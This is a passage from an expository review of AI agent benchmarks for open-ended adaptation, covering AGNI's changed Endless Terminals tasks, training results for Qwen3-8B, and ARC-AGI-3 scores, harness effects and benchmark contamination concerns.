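In the Endless Terminals tasks, telling the agents what had changed recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59% and 82% for individual models. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change during the task. The unrecovered part suggests that some changed tasks were harder even for agents that knew about the change, so the gap doesn't measure only failure to adapt.

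Agents often noticed that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change at similar rates, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of attempts and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Models that adapted poorly were more likely to repeat an approach that had already failed. A judge based on GPT-5.5 classified these stages, so it might have followed GPT-5.5's reasoning more easily.

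In the SAIL-ON programme, characterising a novelty did not significantly help agents adapt. Diagnosis seems more useful in the terminal tasks, perhaps because it identifies the particular assumption that failed. But the study shows only that diagnosis and success are correlated, and a more capable model may simply be better at both.

More reasoning before each action helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort (74.7%) and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

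#### Training on changed environments

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 Endless Terminals tasks that were not in the test. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its success on the original test tasks from 36.3% to 56.9%, but on the changed ones only from 7.1% to 11.1%. When changed versions replaced half of the training tasks, success on the changed test tasks reached 27.6%, while success on the original ones stayed about the same. Training on both the original and changed versions of the same 4,000 tasks gave 29.5% on the changed test tasks.

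The success rate rose to 32.6% without further training when the model was asked to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. A model trained with these labels from the start reached 37.9%. Extra rewards for sensible sequences of labels added at most one more percentage point, and one such reward lowered the success rate to 25.1%.

Another training method, ECHO, also reached 26.3% on changed tasks without training on any. Its adaptation gap was 42.4 points, larger than the untrained model's 29.2, because success on the original tasks rose even more. But the model became more robust as measured by the share of successes it lost when the tasks changed, which fell from 80% before training to 62% after.

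AGNI made the changes for both training and testing, so part of the improvement may come from learning what AGNI's changes are like. On TB-Lite, training on changed tasks raised success only from 2.7% to between 4.1% and 5.0%. The improvement may transfer poorly, but most of those tasks may also have been too hard for such a small model.

#### How the choice of tasks affects the gap

AGNI keeps a change only if it makes the original reference solution fail. This excludes most changes to a computer, such as a new desktop picture, because they don't affect a given task. An agent's performance will therefore drop less in an average week of software updates than in this test.

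Each changed task must also be solved by GPT-5.5 at least once in eight attempts, so very hard changes are mostly missing, especially those that are hard for GPT-5.5. A task that GPT-5.5 solves in only 1% of attempts has an 8% chance of meeting this requirement, while a task it solves half the time has a chance of over 99%.

The researchers had found the assumptions in GPT-5.5's attempts, so they checked whether the changes matter only to that model. The changes matter to other models too. In each of the three sets, at least 90.7% of attempts by the tested models ran into the changed part of the environment, and at most 2.7% succeeded by avoiding it.

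They also balanced the test sets by how hard the original tasks were for a weak model, how much the change hurt that model and how realistic the change seemed. A different balance would give a different average gap. If half the tasks had a gap of 10 points and half had 50, the average would be 30, but if four-fifths had a gap of 10 and the rest had 50, it would be 18. Each of the three average gaps therefore depends on which tasks were selected, and the smallest one doesn't show that agents adapt better when tasks are hard.

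The models in the AGNI results are no longer the strongest. ARC Prize's *Results*, a public table of scores on another family of tests, lists GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, all from November 2026. These models score very high in unfamiliar games, but the AGNI results do not show how well they adapt to changed environments.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The ARC tests began with Chollet's puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, uses interactive games instead. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, states that the player receives only a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions at each step. The game doesn't list its objects, rules or goal, so the player has to find out by acting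 which cells belong together, what each action does and what counts as winning.

People with no prior knowledge of the games solved all 135 of them, as reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Ten people played each game for the first time, and the second-best performance became the human baseline. If this person needed $h$ actions for a level and an agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

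$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

An agent that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%. One that takes 5 gets 100%, because there is no bonus for beating the baseline. Later levels have more weight. The score counts only actions in the game, so an agent can reason for any length of time between moves. It therefore leaves out the computation that Xu and Ren wanted to take into account.

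#### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, every leading model scored below 1%. By late July, Claude Opus 5 held the record with 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The model reduced unfamiliar games to compact sets of logical rules and kept track of them in a shorthand it had invented. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

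These scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. With a "Provider Adapter", it also keeps its reasoning between moves, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports newer models' Standard scores from the results the foundation published on 4 December.

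| Model | Highest listed score | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's result to the harness software. This is only partly right, since models that use the same Standard harness differ by more than 30 points. The harness matters largely because it determines how much of its past the agent can use. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that keeping earlier reasoning and condensing old material tripled an older model's score. In the terms used for changing environments, such settings increase the agent's capacity. The two columns describe agents with different memories, so neither gives the agent's "true" score.

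#### Developers' knowledge in the harness

A harness can also contain solutions, so a high score can reflect its developers' experience with a game rather than the agent's ability to handle a new one. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% in a game the harness's developers knew and zero in an unfamiliar game.

Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, is a less clear case. It makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and plan with it. This method is general, and it reached 99% on the public games with Claude models. But developers can study the public games, and the researchers used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80, then kept the better result. The score therefore doesn't show how Schema would do on hidden games.

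The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet's rule excludes any harness that developers made for the test or that contains knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every customer can use. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so nobody can memorise them. In the 2026 competition for open-source systems, the winning team scored 72.56%. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release about the runner-up, puts that team 1.40 points behind.

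Keeping a test's games private doesn't prevent developers from training on similar ones. The Decoder's article on Opus 5 points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the test. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8, its predecessor, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning considers this consistent with training on this type of game, although the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used. Opus 5 is also a model from July, so its results don't show whether the November models have the same weakness.

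ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as a limited test in closed environments and does not treat a near-perfect score as proof of AGI, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. The scores do show that current models can work out the rules and goals of many unfamiliar games about as efficiently as capable human beginners. ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, which Faisal describes as aimed at tasks that require inventing new ideas. Its strategy is to keep designing new problems, and each version so far has stayed difficult only until developers and their models caught up.

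### Which part of openness each test captures

| Test | Changing causal relations | New problems | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Open World | Relations among larger wholes keep changing while the agent lives there | Unlimited pairs of present and target states | The generating process and the relations among the smallest parts |
| AGNI | One assumption from earlier experience no longer holds | New variants of existing software tasks | The instruction, the grader and, after the initial change, the environment's rules |
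| ARC-AGI-3 | The agent must discover each game's relations, but the test doesn't depend on their changing afterwards | Unfamiliar games with unstated goals | The grid and the general format |

ARC-AGI-3 leaves the most for the agent to find out, because it doesn't even state the goal. It comes closest to testing how an agent acts in an unfamiliar situation, and its later levels reward the agent for using what it learned in earlier ones. But it doesn't require an agent that has worked out a game to notice when its knowledge is out of date.

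AGNI tests this, but only once per task. The change is in place before the agent starts, and it conflicts with habits the agent learned in training. The study uses "adaptation" to mean recovery within a single attempt, while Xu and Ren use it to mean improvement over a series of similar problems, which AGNI does not measure. The AGNI paper also notes that its results don't establish reliable adaptation to several changes at once, in very long tasks, or in open-ended use.

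Only the Artificial Open World would repeatedly take an agent through the whole cycle of learning, falling back and recovering. Testers could approximate this with existing parts by letting an agent master a hidden game, having a program change one rule without notice, waiting for the agent to recover and then changing another rule. They would also have to check, as AGNI does, that each changed game is still solvable. However, the program would choose its changes from a range its developers had set, and other developers could prepare their agents for that range.
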